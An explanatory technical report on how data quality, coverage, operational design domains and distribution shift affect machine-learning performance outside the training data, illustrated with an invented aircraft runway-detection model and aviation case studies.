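# How data quality, information content, domain and range affect machine learning performance outside the training distribution

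## What it means for a model to work outside its training data

A machine learning model is a function that a computer fits to data. Its users rarely control the conditions it is later used in. When a hospital replaces its scanner or a bank changes its lending policy, the inputs or the correct answers can stop following the pattern of the training data. *Out-of-distribution performance* is how well the model works after such a change. It depends partly on the model's design and largely on four properties of the training data: how correct the records are, how much they reveal about the relation the model must learn, which conditions they cover, and what span of values they contain.

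### Learning from examples

In supervised learning, the training data pair each input with its correct answer, called the label. The calculations here use an invented example in which a model must find the runway in photographs that an aircraft's camera takes during the approach. The input is the image, and the label is the position of the runway's corners, which a person has marked by hand. A training algorithm runs the model on the images and computes a loss, a number that grows with the distance between the corners the model predicts and the marked ones. It then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss, and repeats these steps until the loss stops falling.

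The training distribution, P, is the pattern of inputs and correct answers from which the records come. An engineer would like to know the model's average loss over everything P could produce, but nobody can compute this without having all of P, so training uses the average loss over the available records. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) call the first average the true risk and the second the empirical risk in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*. With enough records, the empirical risk approaches the true risk, but only if the inputs the model later receives come from the same distribution.

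A model's score on its training records overstates its performance, because the algorithm fitted the parameters to those records. Engineers therefore set some records aside at random and score the model on them instead. This removes the bias, but the held-out records come from the same distribution as the training data, P, so the score estimates performance only under P. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the risk under a new distribution Q as the risk under P plus the difference in risk between Q and P. The equation is true by definition, and it shows that a held-out score estimates only the first term.

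Suppose a model finds the runway in 98.1% of 5,000 held-out images, each from a different landing approach. The 95% margin of error is about ±0.4 percentage points, and with 50,000 images it would shrink to about ±0.12. But if every image shows daylight or dusk, accuracy at night could still be anything from 0 to 100%, and adding more such images would not narrow that range.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* uses the term "generalisation capability" only for unseen data from the same distribution as the training set.

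### Four properties of the data

Data quality is how correctly and consistently the records and labels describe the things they stand for. A temperature of 40 °F recorded as 40 in a column of Celsius values is a quality fault that is hard to find, because 40 °C is a believable temperature. EASA calls an error that falls within the permitted range an inlier.

Standards often define data quality more broadly. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024) lists accuracy, balance, diversity and representativeness among its characteristics. This broader definition suits a procurement checklist but is less helpful for working out why a model failed, since a dataset whose records are all flawless may cover only summer days. From here on, this report uses "quality" in the narrow sense.

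Information content is how much a data set reveals about the relation the model must learn, as distinct from how many records it has. A thousand frames from different approaches reveal far more than a thousand consecutive frames from one approach, which are nearly identical. The kind of variation matters as well as the amount. Zhao points out that if a misleading cue matches the label equally well in every training environment, the data contain no evidence that the cue is unreliable.

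Domain means the kinds of inputs and operating conditions that a data set contains or a model must handle. Photographs of dogs form one domain and drawings of dogs another. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, 2024) uses this distinction to separate image collections. The domain of the invented runway model would include night approaches and snow-covered airfields if the aircraft must land in those conditions.

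Range is the span of values of a measured quantity. If the invented training images were all taken between one and three nautical miles out, an image taken at five miles is outside the range. Mathematicians use the terms differently, calling a function's set of possible inputs its domain and its set of outputs its range. Below, range refers to inputs unless outputs are specified. The range of outputs can also matter, as with a house-price model trained only on sales below £800,000.

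EASA uses "completeness" to mean that a data set sufficiently covers the conditions in which the model must work. Data managers more often use it to mean that no values are missing. datamanagement.wiki's *Completeness* gives the example of a customer called Johnson with no e-mail address on file. A table can meet either definition without meeting the other. We call EASA's sense "coverage" and treat missing values as a matter of data quality.

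### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the distribution of the data on which the model is used. If X is the input and Y is the correct answer, P(X) is how often each input occurs, P(Y) is how often each answer occurs, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each answer given the input. The joint distribution factors in two equivalent ways, P(X,Y) = P(X)P(Y|X) = P(Y)P(X|Y), and each type of shift is named for the factor that changes.

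- Covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. A speech recogniser that learned mostly from young adults starts to take calls from older people. A given sound still stands for the same word.

- Label shift: P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. In January a larger share of a clinic's patients have influenza, with the same symptoms as patients who had it in July.

- Conditional shift, also known as concept shift or concept drift: P(Y|X) changes. A bank tightens its loan policy, and an application that would have succeeded last year now fails.

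Real cases are not always easy to classify. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives rising wages as an example of covariate shift. As incomes grow, a model that rates borrowers by income gradually becomes less accurate. This is covariate shift if each income still carries the same risk of default. But prices usually rise too, which leaves a borrower on a given salary worse off than before, and that is conditional shift. Telling which has happened requires facts about borrowers that a histogram of incomes doesn't show. Zhao thinks the most common mistake in the area is to name the shift without checking whether the part assumed to be stable really is.

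Label shift and conditional shift also overlap, although the short definitions don't show this. Suppose the invented runway system has a first stage that decides only whether a runway is in view. A pale straight strip appears in 80% of images with a runway and in 20% of images without one, because roads look similar. When 10% of all images contain a runway, an image with a strip contains one with probability 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), about 31%. Raising the share of runway images to 40% increases this probability, which is P(Y|X), to 0.32/(0.32 + 0.12), about 73%, even though runways and roads look the same as before.

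*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that the literature often doesn't specify what happens to the factors a definition leaves out, and its own table of shifts leaves those entries blank. In the table, both P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) change under concept shift. The discussion below uses this convention to separate concept shift from label shift. If P(Y|X) changes only because the answer frequencies change, the shift is label shift.

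### New proportions and new inputs

"Out of distribution" has two meanings in the literature, which lead to different expectations. *Explanation Shift* (2023) uses it for new data whose input distribution differs at all from the training distribution. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses it for inputs outside the in-distribution set. If the training data include dusk flights, a month with more of them than usual would be out of distribution under the first definition but not the second.

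The support of a distribution, which is the set of inputs it can produce, however rarely, separates the two situations. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) formally defines a point as belonging to the support if every open region around it, however small, has positive probability. Because support is a property of the distribution rather than the sample, a photograph that nobody has taken before can lie well inside it.

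The first case is familiar inputs in new proportions. The invented runway model finds the runway in 99% of daylight images and 90% of dusk images. Its training mix was 90% daylight and 10% dusk, which gives the overall accuracy of 98.1%. If the aircraft moves to a route where half the approaches are at dusk, expected accuracy is 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 90% = 94.5%. An engineer can calculate this before the first flight on the new route, as long as dusk there looks like dusk in the training data.

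Accuracy can fall much more steeply when the model relies on a spurious feature, one that predicts the answer in the training data but not in use. Zhao's toy model of this can be applied to the invented first stage. Suppose the correct answer depends only on the runway's shape, but mown grass agrees with it in 95% of training images. A model that learned to look for grass scores 95%. At desert airports, both the agreement and the score drop to 60%. The training data already contained every combination of grass and runway, and the correct answer still depends only on the runway's shape. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes a benchmark taxonomy that separates this case, called correlation shift, from diversity shift, where test inputs come from a region that the training data didn't cover. A model can therefore fail even on familiar inputs, but separately scoring the 5% of training images in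 which grass and runway disagree would have exposed the problem.

Training data provide no evidence about the correct answers for inputs outside the support of the training distribution, as Zhao shows in a short proof. Let A be a set of inputs that has probability zero in training and positive probability in use. Suppose the correct answers in two worlds are the same everywhere except on A, where they are opposite. Both worlds generate the same training data, so a learning algorithm has no basis for behaving differently in them, and any prediction it makes on A is wrong in one of them.

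For the invented first stage, let A be the night images, and suppose they make up 20% of inputs in use. In one world a double row of lights always marks a runway, and in the other it always marks a road. The model gets each night image wrong in exactly one of these worlds, so its night errors across both add up to 20% of all inputs. In at least one world, it is therefore wrong on at least 10% of all inputs, however good its daylight images were.

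Airfield lighting follows published rules, and this knowledge from outside the data set can justify predictions about night approaches that the training data cannot. Classifying night approaches as covariate shift is a little misleading, because covariate shift assumes that P(Y|X) stays the same, and the training distribution does not determine P(Y|X) for inputs outside its support. Chen and Xia prove that, for this reason, the usual measure of conditional shift can take arbitrary values where the training and test supports do not match.

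Extrapolation, or prediction for inputs outside the region the training data occupy, always requires an added assumption. Interpolation, or prediction between known points, requires one too, but a milder one. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) states that smoothness is enough for interpolation, while extrapolation needs a stronger assumption, such as a known formula for the curve or a repeating cycle. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) proves that prediction can succeed outside the training region if, among other conditions, the new input is not too far from it. Error bounds quantify how much such assumptions help.

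An example can easily fall outside the support of the training data even when each variable is within its training range. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) studies the case where only one input varies at a time in the training data but inputs combine freely in the test data. The invented runway data could have the same gap if they included rain in daylight and dry weather at dusk, but never rain at dusk. Checking each variable alone would not reveal it.

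In practice, the boundary is also less sharp than the definition suggests. One night image in a million puts night inside the support, but a model learns almost nothing about night from it. Engineers also can't observe the support directly, so they infer it from how the data was collected, including which airports, months and cameras it came from.

### Acceptable performance

No model works on every kind of data outside its training distribution. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) notes that generalisation is impossible when the test distribution does not resemble the training distribution at all, so any requirement has to limit the shifts it covers. Zhao makes the same point about targets for worst-case performance across a set of environments. No model can meet such a target if the set is so broad that it includes environments with arbitrary labels, but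 a set that is too narrow may omit the environment that matters.

Acceptable performance therefore means a required level, for a stated use, under stated conditions. In aviation and driving, the written specification of those conditions is called the operational design domain. For the invented runway model, the requirement might be to find the runway in at least 95% of images taken by day or at dusk, between one and three nautical miles out, as an aid to a pilot who can also see the runway. The use matters because 95% could be far too low with no pilot watching.

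That wording is still ambiguous. If the 95% is an average over all approaches, the model passes on the training mix and keeps passing until more than about 44% of approaches are at dusk. If the 95% applies to each condition separately, the model already fails, because it reaches only 90% at dusk.

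## Specifying the conditions and value ranges the model must handle

An engineer cannot check either reading of the 95% requirement without an operational design domain (ODD). The term comes from the engineering society SAE International, whose J3016 standard defines the levels of driving automation. In that standard, the ODD applies to a whole driving system and covers conditions such as road types, weather and times of day. EASA borrowed the term but applies it to the part of an aircraft system that contains the model, and uses "operational domain" for the whole system. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a car maker's ODD therefore corresponds to EASA's operational domain. Below, "the system's ODD" refers to the whole system and "the model's ODD" to the part that contains the model.

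### Parameters, ranges and frequencies

An ODD starts as a list of parameters. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sorts these into environmental, operational and system-health parameters. Environmental parameters lie outside the aircraft and include air temperature, wind, rain and dust, plus brightness, contrast and blur for a camera. Operational parameters describe the aircraft's own state, such as its altitude, speed and pitch. System-health parameters state which faults the system must tolerate, such as a failed sensor or a damaged control surface. Engineers probably forget these most easily, because they tend to collect data with working equipment.

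Each parameter needs an allowed range and, where it matters, a distribution of how often each value should occur over a given period. The ranges define which inputs the model must handle. Its average performance also depends on how often each value occurs, which is why the hypothetical runway model's expected accuracy fell when a larger share of approaches took place at dusk.

Specifying a separate range for each variable allows every combination of values within those ranges, but the real domain often includes only some of them. For its runway-detection data set, *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) lets the aircraft roll up to 30° either way when it is 6,000 to 4,500 metres from the runway threshold, up to 15° between 4,500 and 2,500 metres, and up to 10° from there to 280 metres. With a single limit of 30°, the model would have to handle a steeply banked aircraft just before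 landing. Lowering that limit to 10° would exclude the steeper turns allowed farther away.

The invented runway model has this ODD:

| Parameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Light | day, dusk, night |
| Weather | clear, rain, fog |
| Runway surface | asphalt, concrete |
| Distance | near (1 to 1.5 nautical miles), middle (1.5 to 2), far (2 to 3) |

This makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 54 combinations. Adding one health parameter with two values, such as a clean or dirty lens, would double the number to 108.

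Words like "fog" need a measurable boundary. Meteorologists use the word for visibility below 1,000 metres. In those conditions a runway one nautical mile (1,852 metres) away is invisible, so no camera model could find it. The example therefore uses "fog" to mean fog thin enough for a person to make out the runway in the image, and anything denser is outside the ODD.

The specification should also give the frequency of a combination of conditions wherever those conditions tend to occur together, because their separate frequencies don't determine it. Suppose 10% of approaches take place at night and 5% in fog. If darkness and fog were independent, 50 in 10,000 approaches would have both. But fog often forms at night, and the two percentages are compatible with any number from 0 to 500. Frequencies also depend on location. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) note in *How to design a dataset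 compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* that Toulouse and Montreal would need different weather distributions.

### From the aircraft down to the model

Aerospace engineers divide the requirements for a whole aircraft among its subsystems. Kaakai and colleagues similarly pass the operational design domain (ODD) down from the system to the "ML constituent", and then to the model. The ML constituent consists of one or more models and the software that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs. The model's ODD can be the same as the system's, larger for robustness, or smaller to keep the design feasible.

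One example is a flight envelope, the set of altitudes and speeds at which an aircraft must work properly. In this example, an ML constituent handles the takeoff part of the envelope, from −1,300 to 15,000 feet and from Mach 0 to 0.4, where the Mach number is the ratio of the aircraft's speed to the local speed of sound. There are too few records of takeoffs below sea level, so the engineers restrict the model to altitudes of 0 feet and above.

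The aircraft may still take off from an airfield below sea level. The constituent must accept those inputs but keep them from reaching the model, for example by routing them to a conventional function. The invented runway system could do the same if it had no night images. Its model would cover the 36 combinations with day or dusk light, and the pilot would land without the aid in the 18 night combinations.

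The operating conditions specified for the system must also be translated into image properties for a camera model, because its input is pixels. Cappi and colleagues use the geometry of the landing approach to calculate where the runway can appear in an image. For instance, when the aircraft's pitch is between −8° and 0°, the runway never appears at the very top or bottom. They also translate weather into ranges of brightness and contrast.

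They also ask experts which visible features matter. A person needs the runway's four-sided shape and its main markings, and may find tyre marks or a control tower helpful. The colour of the surrounding vegetation should not matter. A model that relies on it, like the invented one that learned to detect mown grass, has a bias that the engineers should remove by changing the data or retraining.

### Six categories of data

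Once the limits exist, Kaakai and colleagues sort records by their position relative to them:

- Nominal data lie inside the ODD and are correct.

- Outliers lie outside it.

- Edge cases have exactly one parameter at its limit. For the takeoff model, Mach 0.1 at 0 feet is one.

- Corner cases have two or more parameters at their limits. Mach 0.4 at 0 feet is feasible. Mach 0 at 15,000 feet is infeasible, because no runway exists at that altitude, and so counts as an outlier.

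- Inliers are the errors described earlier that land inside the permitted range. A scaling mistake can turn a record at Mach 0.35 and 20,000 feet into one at 2,000 feet, which looks like an ordinary takeoff.

- Novelties are inside the ODD according to the listed parameters, but would be outside it if the list included a parameter that someone left out.

The paper's formal definition of a corner case requires only "at least one" parameter to be at its limit, which would make every edge case also a corner case. The paper's worked examples and its statement that the categories do not overlap fit only the definition given here.

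A record's category depends on whether it is assessed for the model or for the constituent around it. For example, Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet is an outlier for the model but a feasible corner case for the constituent. Labeling this record only "out of domain" loses that distinction, so the data set doesn't show which part of the system should handle such inputs.

For edge and corner cases, Kaakai and colleagues suggest additional training data and a monitor for extreme values. The system should stop outliers before they reach the model, and engineers should examine them later in case the ODD ought to have included them. An inlier looks normal by itself, so the paper proposes cross-checking it against a different kind of input, for example by comparing an altitude based on air pressure with one based on satellite position.

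Novelties are the hardest to detect because they involve a parameter the engineers didn't know to list, so they couldn't have designed a monitor to recognise it. An output outside the model's plausible range sometimes reveals the problem, but the main defence is a thorough search for parameters during development.

### Two errors in the specification

The first error is omitting a parameter. The flight envelope lists altitude and Mach number but not air temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number there. Kaakai and colleagues describe an input of Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet that gets the response appropriate to Mach 0.225. The figures are illustrative, and real temperature differences would have a much smaller effect, but the input passes every range check in the specification.

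The invented runway ODD has the same kind of gap because it doesn't mention snow. A snow-covered concrete runway seen from the near distance on a clear day belongs to one of the 54 combinations. The data could contain thousands of images of that combination, with none showing snow.

A missing parameter can also make good data look wrong. If an ODD limited roll to 10° and ignored distance, a normal turn 5,000 metres out would count as an outlier. Adding distance to the ODD would make the turn nominal.

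The second error is to specify a narrower domain than the system operates in. For example, heavy aircraft, such as cargo aircraft, often exceed a specified limit of Mach 0.4 during takeoff. Either the designers meant to exclude these aircraft, or they missed a requirement and will discover in service that the actual limit is about Mach 0.5. This error is easier to detect than a missing parameter, since a simple check on the Mach number will flag every takeoff that exceeds the limit. Correcting it requires raising the limit in the specification and adding training and test data between Mach 0.4 and 0.5.

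Training a model to handle a margin beyond the specified limits gives some protection when inputs exceed them. Bougacha and colleagues define an "Extended ODD" (operational design domain), which covers cases where a parameter exceeds its normal range but stays within twice the limit. They trained one detector to find only runways inside the ODD and another to find those in the margin as well. The test set contained 8,178 runways in the margin, of which the first detector found 4,632 and the second found 7,808.

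The second detector scored lower inside the strict ODD, with a mean average precision of 0.627 against 0.697. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed runways and false detections. Part of that loss arises because the scoring counts a correctly located runway in the margin as a false detection. Such a detection is a real fault only if the rest of the aircraft's system cannot handle it.

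### A procedure for deriving an ODD

Kaakai and colleagues describe what an operational design domain should contain but leave the process of developing one to later work. Werner and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, propose such a process. They tried it on PYCASX, a program that uses neural networks to advise pilots how to avoid colliding with another aircraft.

The procedure begins with a concept of operations, a plain description of who will use the system, for what purpose and in which situations. It also describes what happens in situations outside the system's limits. The developers derive the system's ODD from this description, then break the system down into functions and mark the ones that a model will perform. In PYCASX, the networks choose the advice, while conventional components locate the aircraft and alert the pilot.

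Next, the developers decide which attributes of the system's ODD matter to each model, and in what form. PYCASX covers altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet, but the network for vertical avoidance needs only the difference in altitude between the two aircraft. Each aircraft can climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, and the network's time range extends to 60 seconds. The aircraft can therefore close a gap of at most 10,000 feet in that time, so the network must handle differences from −10,000 to 10,000 feet. The developers then add sensor characteristics, look for further attributes in a diagram of the objects involved and in existing data sets, and ask experts to review the result.

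The finished ODD is a table with one row per attribute. The columns state whether the condition is included or excluded, its value and unit, its distribution, and the sensor that supplies it. The method assumes that anything missing from the table has no effect on the system, and the developers must validate that assumption.

Werner and colleagues count 16 attributes for the network that handles horizontal avoidance, although their table has 18 rows. An earlier ODD for the same use, from the MLEAP research consortium, has six. Their additions include the type of aircraft, without which the data could include helicopters, and how quickly the pilot's own aircraft can turn, which can change the best advice.

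The longer table still has weaknesses. It sets the pilot's reaction time to 0 seconds and the GPS error to none. Read literally, it excludes every flight with a human pilot, a more extreme form of the cargo-aircraft error. The distribution column is empty for every attribute that can vary because the developers intend to fill it in after collecting data, but a distribution copied from those data cannot show whether they match the conditions of use. The format also cannot express conditions that link several parameters or change over time, such as the roll limits that depend on distance.

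The method's developers judged that it fully met 8 of the 11 EASA requirements they list and partly met the other three. This was a single trial on a system that already had detailed aviation standards, and Werner and colleagues recommend trying the method next on a use case without such standards.

### Scenarios on the road, records in the air

Road-vehicle engineers usually describe operating conditions through scenarios. ISO 34503 (2023) sets requirements for a hierarchical list of conditions used to define a driving system's operational design domain (ODD), from which engineers then derive scenarios. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, describe a scenario as a series of snapshots. A "logical" scenario gives ranges, such as driving between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. with some rain, and a "concrete" one gives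 each parameter a starting value.

Test teams can share these scenarios. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes SUNRISE, a European project that connects separate scenario databases so that users can search them all for tests that fit a particular ODD.

Kaakai and colleagues organise the domain around data records instead. They argue that aviation cannot simply adopt the automotive guidance, because it has its own regulations, safety-assessment practices and stricter assurance requirements. A cyclist who appears from behind a bus is dangerous because of the order of events, which a scenario captures and a list of speeds and distances does not. But engineers need ranges and distributions, rather than a library of scenarios, to work out how many training images to collect at each level of brightness and to check whether the current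 camera image is within limits.

The record-based description is therefore the more useful starting point for a model that processes one image at a time. It can also include some history. For example, *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) defines each input as 25 time steps of 14 flight parameters, or 350 values. In practice, developers mix the approaches. Werner and colleagues begin with scenarios, and Cappi and colleagues recommend adding scenarios to the numerical limits, such as a crosswind landing where the aircraft approaches at an angle and then straightens.

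### When nobody can list every condition

One objection to specifying the conditions is that open environments contain too many to list. Cappi and colleagues concede that the list for a vision system "could be infinite", depending on the level of detail. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) observe in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that engineers mostly use machine learning when they cannot fully specify the domain, since a model can learn from examples instead. *SCOUT* (2025) likewise calls it impractical to expose a driving system to every possible event.

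Developers can narrow the operational design domain (ODD) until they can describe it. Cappi and colleagues first required the striped markings that most runways have at the threshold, only one runway in position for the approach, and an unobstructed view of it. They then limited the ODD to clear daylight because their image generator could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes, not for any reason related to how aircraft land.

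Narrowing the conditions a model must handle can exclude common situations. The first version of Bougacha and colleagues' data set covered only single-runway airports, but they report that about 80% of commercial air traffic uses airports with two or more runways. The new version includes those airports but still assumes optimal weather.

The helicopter project narrows its ODD where data are scarce and also where the model performs badly. The second reason calls for caution because excluding the conditions in which a model fails raises its score without improving the model, and the helicopter may still fly in those conditions. A specification should therefore state how much of the expected use the ODD still covers. If the invented runway ODD excluded night and fog, it would still cover between 85% and 90% of approaches at the frequencies assumed above. A comparable restriction would defeat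 the purpose of a chatbot that people can ask anything.

A narrow ODD also protects only if the system enforces it. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) makes the surrounding architecture responsible for ensuring that the model receives only inputs consistent with its defined domain. The helicopter estimator marks its output as invalid when the input is outside the ODD.

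Dario and colleagues tested such a guard on their runway detector, which made errors on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images. Checking the aircraft's position and orientation against the ODD caught errors on 4.6% of all images, but it also rejected another 15.9% that the detector had handled correctly. With two more monitors, one for unusual image properties and one for unusual values inside the model, the system caught about half the errors and rejected 31.1% of images unnecessarily. They consider this insufficient for safety-critical use. They also found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images, about 64%, were inside the ODD, so the guard is needed during data collection as well as in flight.

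When experts cannot write the ODD, another option is to derive it from recorded operations. Christensen and colleagues give each recorded condition a bell-shaped function αᵢ(x), which equals 1 at that condition and falls towards 0 with distance. They combine these functions as α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(x)) and count a condition x as inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a chosen threshold.

This method follows the data more closely than a convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every record. In a test on collision-avoidance data, one region was left out to see whether each method would exclude it. The hull wrongly admitted 54.7% of the test points from that region, while this method admitted 4.2%. Supplying examples from the region as conditions to exclude reduced its error to 0.55%.

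The result shows where records are dense, not where operation is safe. Christensen and colleagues warn that the derived ODD includes dangerous conditions if they occur in the records and excludes valid conditions that nobody recorded. The method also cannot find a missing parameter, because it uses only the parameters someone chose to record. If the runway data had no column for snow, the derived ODD would omit snow, just as the handwritten one did.

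Experts and recorded data can each reveal some of the other's omissions, but neither can prove that the list is complete. Kaakai and colleagues expect engineers to find some gaps only in testing or in service, and then to add a parameter or change a range. This may be acceptable for the invented runway aid, because the pilot can ignore the model on the first snowy approach.

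## Measuring how much of the required domain the data cover

The simplest way to compare data with an ODD is to check one parameter at a time. Engineers find the smallest and largest value of each quantity in the data, or list the categories that occur, and compare them with the ODD. This catches gross omissions, such as a data set with no night images, but misses large gaps within a range. For example, images taken at 1 and 3 nautical miles span the whole required range even if there are none in between. Splitting the range into intervals, as the invented runway ODD does with near, middle and far, reveals such gaps but doesn't show which values of different parameters occur together.

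Suppose the invented runway data contain every combination of light, surface and distance in clear weather and in rain, but fog appears only in daytime images from the near distance. All 11 values in the ODD's table still occur somewhere in the data, so the per-parameter check gives 100% coverage and doesn't detect the missing combinations with fog.

### Counting combinations

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) applies a method from software testing to data sets. A program may fail only when two or three particular settings coincide, and trying every combination of all the settings takes too long, so testers count combinations of a few settings at a time.

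A t-way combination gives one value to each of t parameters. "Fog at dusk" is a two-way combination, and "fog at dusk on concrete" is a three-way one. If Uᵗ is the set of all valid t-way combinations and Dᵗ is the set of those that occur in the data set D, the t-way combinatorial coverage is

CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|,

where the bars stand for the number of combinations in a set.

The runway ODD has 45 possible pairs. The fog data lack four of them: fog with dusk, fog with night, fog with the middle distance and fog with the far distance. Coverage falls as the combinations get larger:

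| Parameters combined | Required | Present | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 | 100% |
| 2 | 45 | 41 | 91% |
| 3 | 81 | 65 | 80% |
| 4 (full combinations) | 54 | 38 | 70% |

All four percentages describe the same images, so a coverage figure means little without the value of t. The percentages can also differ much more than they do here. Nine well-chosen full combinations can include all 45 pairs, so a data set could cover 100% of the pairs but only 17% of the full combinations.

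Cody and colleagues note that interactions among a few components cause nearly all failures in conventional software. This is the case for stopping at pairs or triples, but it may not carry over to a trained model, which has no separate piece of code for each setting.

Coverage also depends on which combinations the engineers count as valid. They might decide that fog thin enough to see through at two nautical miles is really mist, and exclude fog at the far distance. Pair coverage would then rise to 41 of 44 (93%), and coverage of full combinations to 38 of 48 (79%), without any new images. Coverage reports should therefore list the exclusions and the reasons for them.

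### Comparing two data sets

Combinatorial coverage compares data with a specification. To compare one data set with another, Cody and colleagues use set difference combinatorial coverage. If D_S is the training set and D_T is a set of new data, it is

SDCCᵗ(D_T, D_S) = |D_Tᵗ \ D_Sᵗ| / |D_Tᵗ|,

where the backslash means "in the first set but not in the second". The result is the share of the combinations in the new data that the training data lack. Despite the word "coverage" in the name, 0 is the best score and 1 is the worst.

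The measure depends on the order of the two sets. Suppose the invented aircraft moves to a route with only concrete runways, where every kind of light, weather and distance occurs in every combination. The new data contain 36 pairs, and the training data lack four of them, so the measure is 4/36, or 11%. This is the share of pairs in the new data that the model didn't train on. Swapping the sets gives 9/41, or 22%, because the training data contain 41 pairs and the new data lack the nine that involve asphalt. This second figure only means that some of the model's training will go unused on the new route.

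Cody and colleagues tested the link between this measure and accuracy on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. They trained a neural network on 9,000 upright images and tested it on digits rotated by 15° to 90°. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether its shape contains a closed loop, how much ink it has, and its region on a map produced by an autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it, and similar images tend to end up close together on such a map. The results for pairs were:

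| Rotation | Accuracy | Pairs in the rotated images that upright images lack | Pairs in the upright images that rotated images lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 6% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 9% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 15% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 25% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% |

Accuracy follows the last column, which measures how much of the training data's variety is missing from the test. The third column, which measures what the training data lack, hardly predicts accuracy, though an engineer would expect it to. It is 7% at 15°, 60° and 75°, where accuracy is 95%, 27% and 20% respectively.

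Cody and colleagues present this correlation as a refutation of Li and colleagues, who in 2019 found no link between coverage and errors. It is weak evidence against that finding, because Li and colleagues measured a different quantity, the coverage of neurons inside a network. The table also has only seven rows, all from one data set, and any quantity that changes steadily with the angle would correlate with accuracy in the same way. The correlation did not appear in early experiments that left out the autoencoder map, because the other factors hardly change when a digit rotates. Without the map, rotation would have been a missing parameter, like snow in the runway ODD.

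Coverage was more useful for sorting individual images. Cody and colleagues counted a rotated image as uncovered if the upright images lacked at least one of its six pairs. The network correctly classified 96% of covered images and 81% of uncovered ones at 15°, and 49% and 18% at 45°. Uncovered images were harder at every angle, so they make a demanding test set. But the network also failed on many covered images. At 90°, 6,848 of the 10,000 images were covered, and it classified only 21% of those correctly. Sorting also requires knowing the correct digit, which is one of the four factors, so it can't flag risky images once the network is in use and the digit is unknown.

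A further experiment compared a network trained on 9,000 digits rotated by 15° with one trained on 12,000 digits divided equally among 0°, 15° and 30°. Both scored 99% on new images at 15°. On 30,000 images at 30°, 45° and 60°, the wider training set reduced the number of uncovered images from 1,337 to 232, and overall accuracy rose from about 73% to 85%. Better coverage can explain only a small part of this gain, because the 1,337 images make up less than 5% of the test and most of the improvement came on images that the narrower set already covered. The wider set also had a third more images and included one of the test angles.

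Pair coverage is therefore useful for finding gaps in the data, but it predicts accuracy poorly, so even a complete set of pairs doesn't show that the model works. A missing pair is a reason to test that condition or collect data for it.

### Estimating how often the model will meet something new

Combinatorial coverage gives every combination the same weight, however rarely it occurs, and treats a combination as covered after a single image. The 16 full combinations missing from the invented runway data make up 30% of those in the ODD, but all of them involve fog, which occurs on only 5% of approaches at the frequencies assumed earlier. To find out how often the model will face unfamiliar conditions, engineers need to estimate how probable those conditions are.

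The Good–Turing method estimates the total probability of combinations of conditions that nobody has recorded yet. I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Each record belongs to one state, meaning one particular combination of conditions. If f₁ states occur exactly once among n records, the estimated total probability of unseen states is f₁/n.

If we set aside one of the n records at random, its state is missing from the remaining records only if it occurred exactly once, and the chance of picking such a record is f₁/n. The record set aside stands in for the next observation, so f₁/n is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will have a state not yet in the data.

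Suppose the operator of the invented runway aid makes 500 pilot flights and defines each flight's state by its light, weather, surface, distance and airport. If 30 states occur exactly once, an estimated 30/500, or 6%, of further flights will have a state that no pilot flight had.

One earlier record may be too few for a model to have learned anything about a state. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore add a threshold τ, the smallest number of records that counts as adequate support. Blind-spot mass is the total probability of all states with fewer records than that:

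B(τ) = Σ P(x) · 1{N(x) < τ}.

Here P(x) is the probability of state x in use, N(x) is the number of records in that state, and the last factor equals 1 if N(x) is below τ and 0 otherwise. With τ = 1, blind-spot mass is the probability of the unseen states, which f₁/n estimates.

Pal and colleagues then split the model's overall accuracy into two parts:

accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy in supported states + B × accuracy in blind states.

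If the invented runway model is right in 99% of supported states and 60% of unseen ones, its overall accuracy is 0.94 × 99% + 0.06 × 60% = 96.7%.

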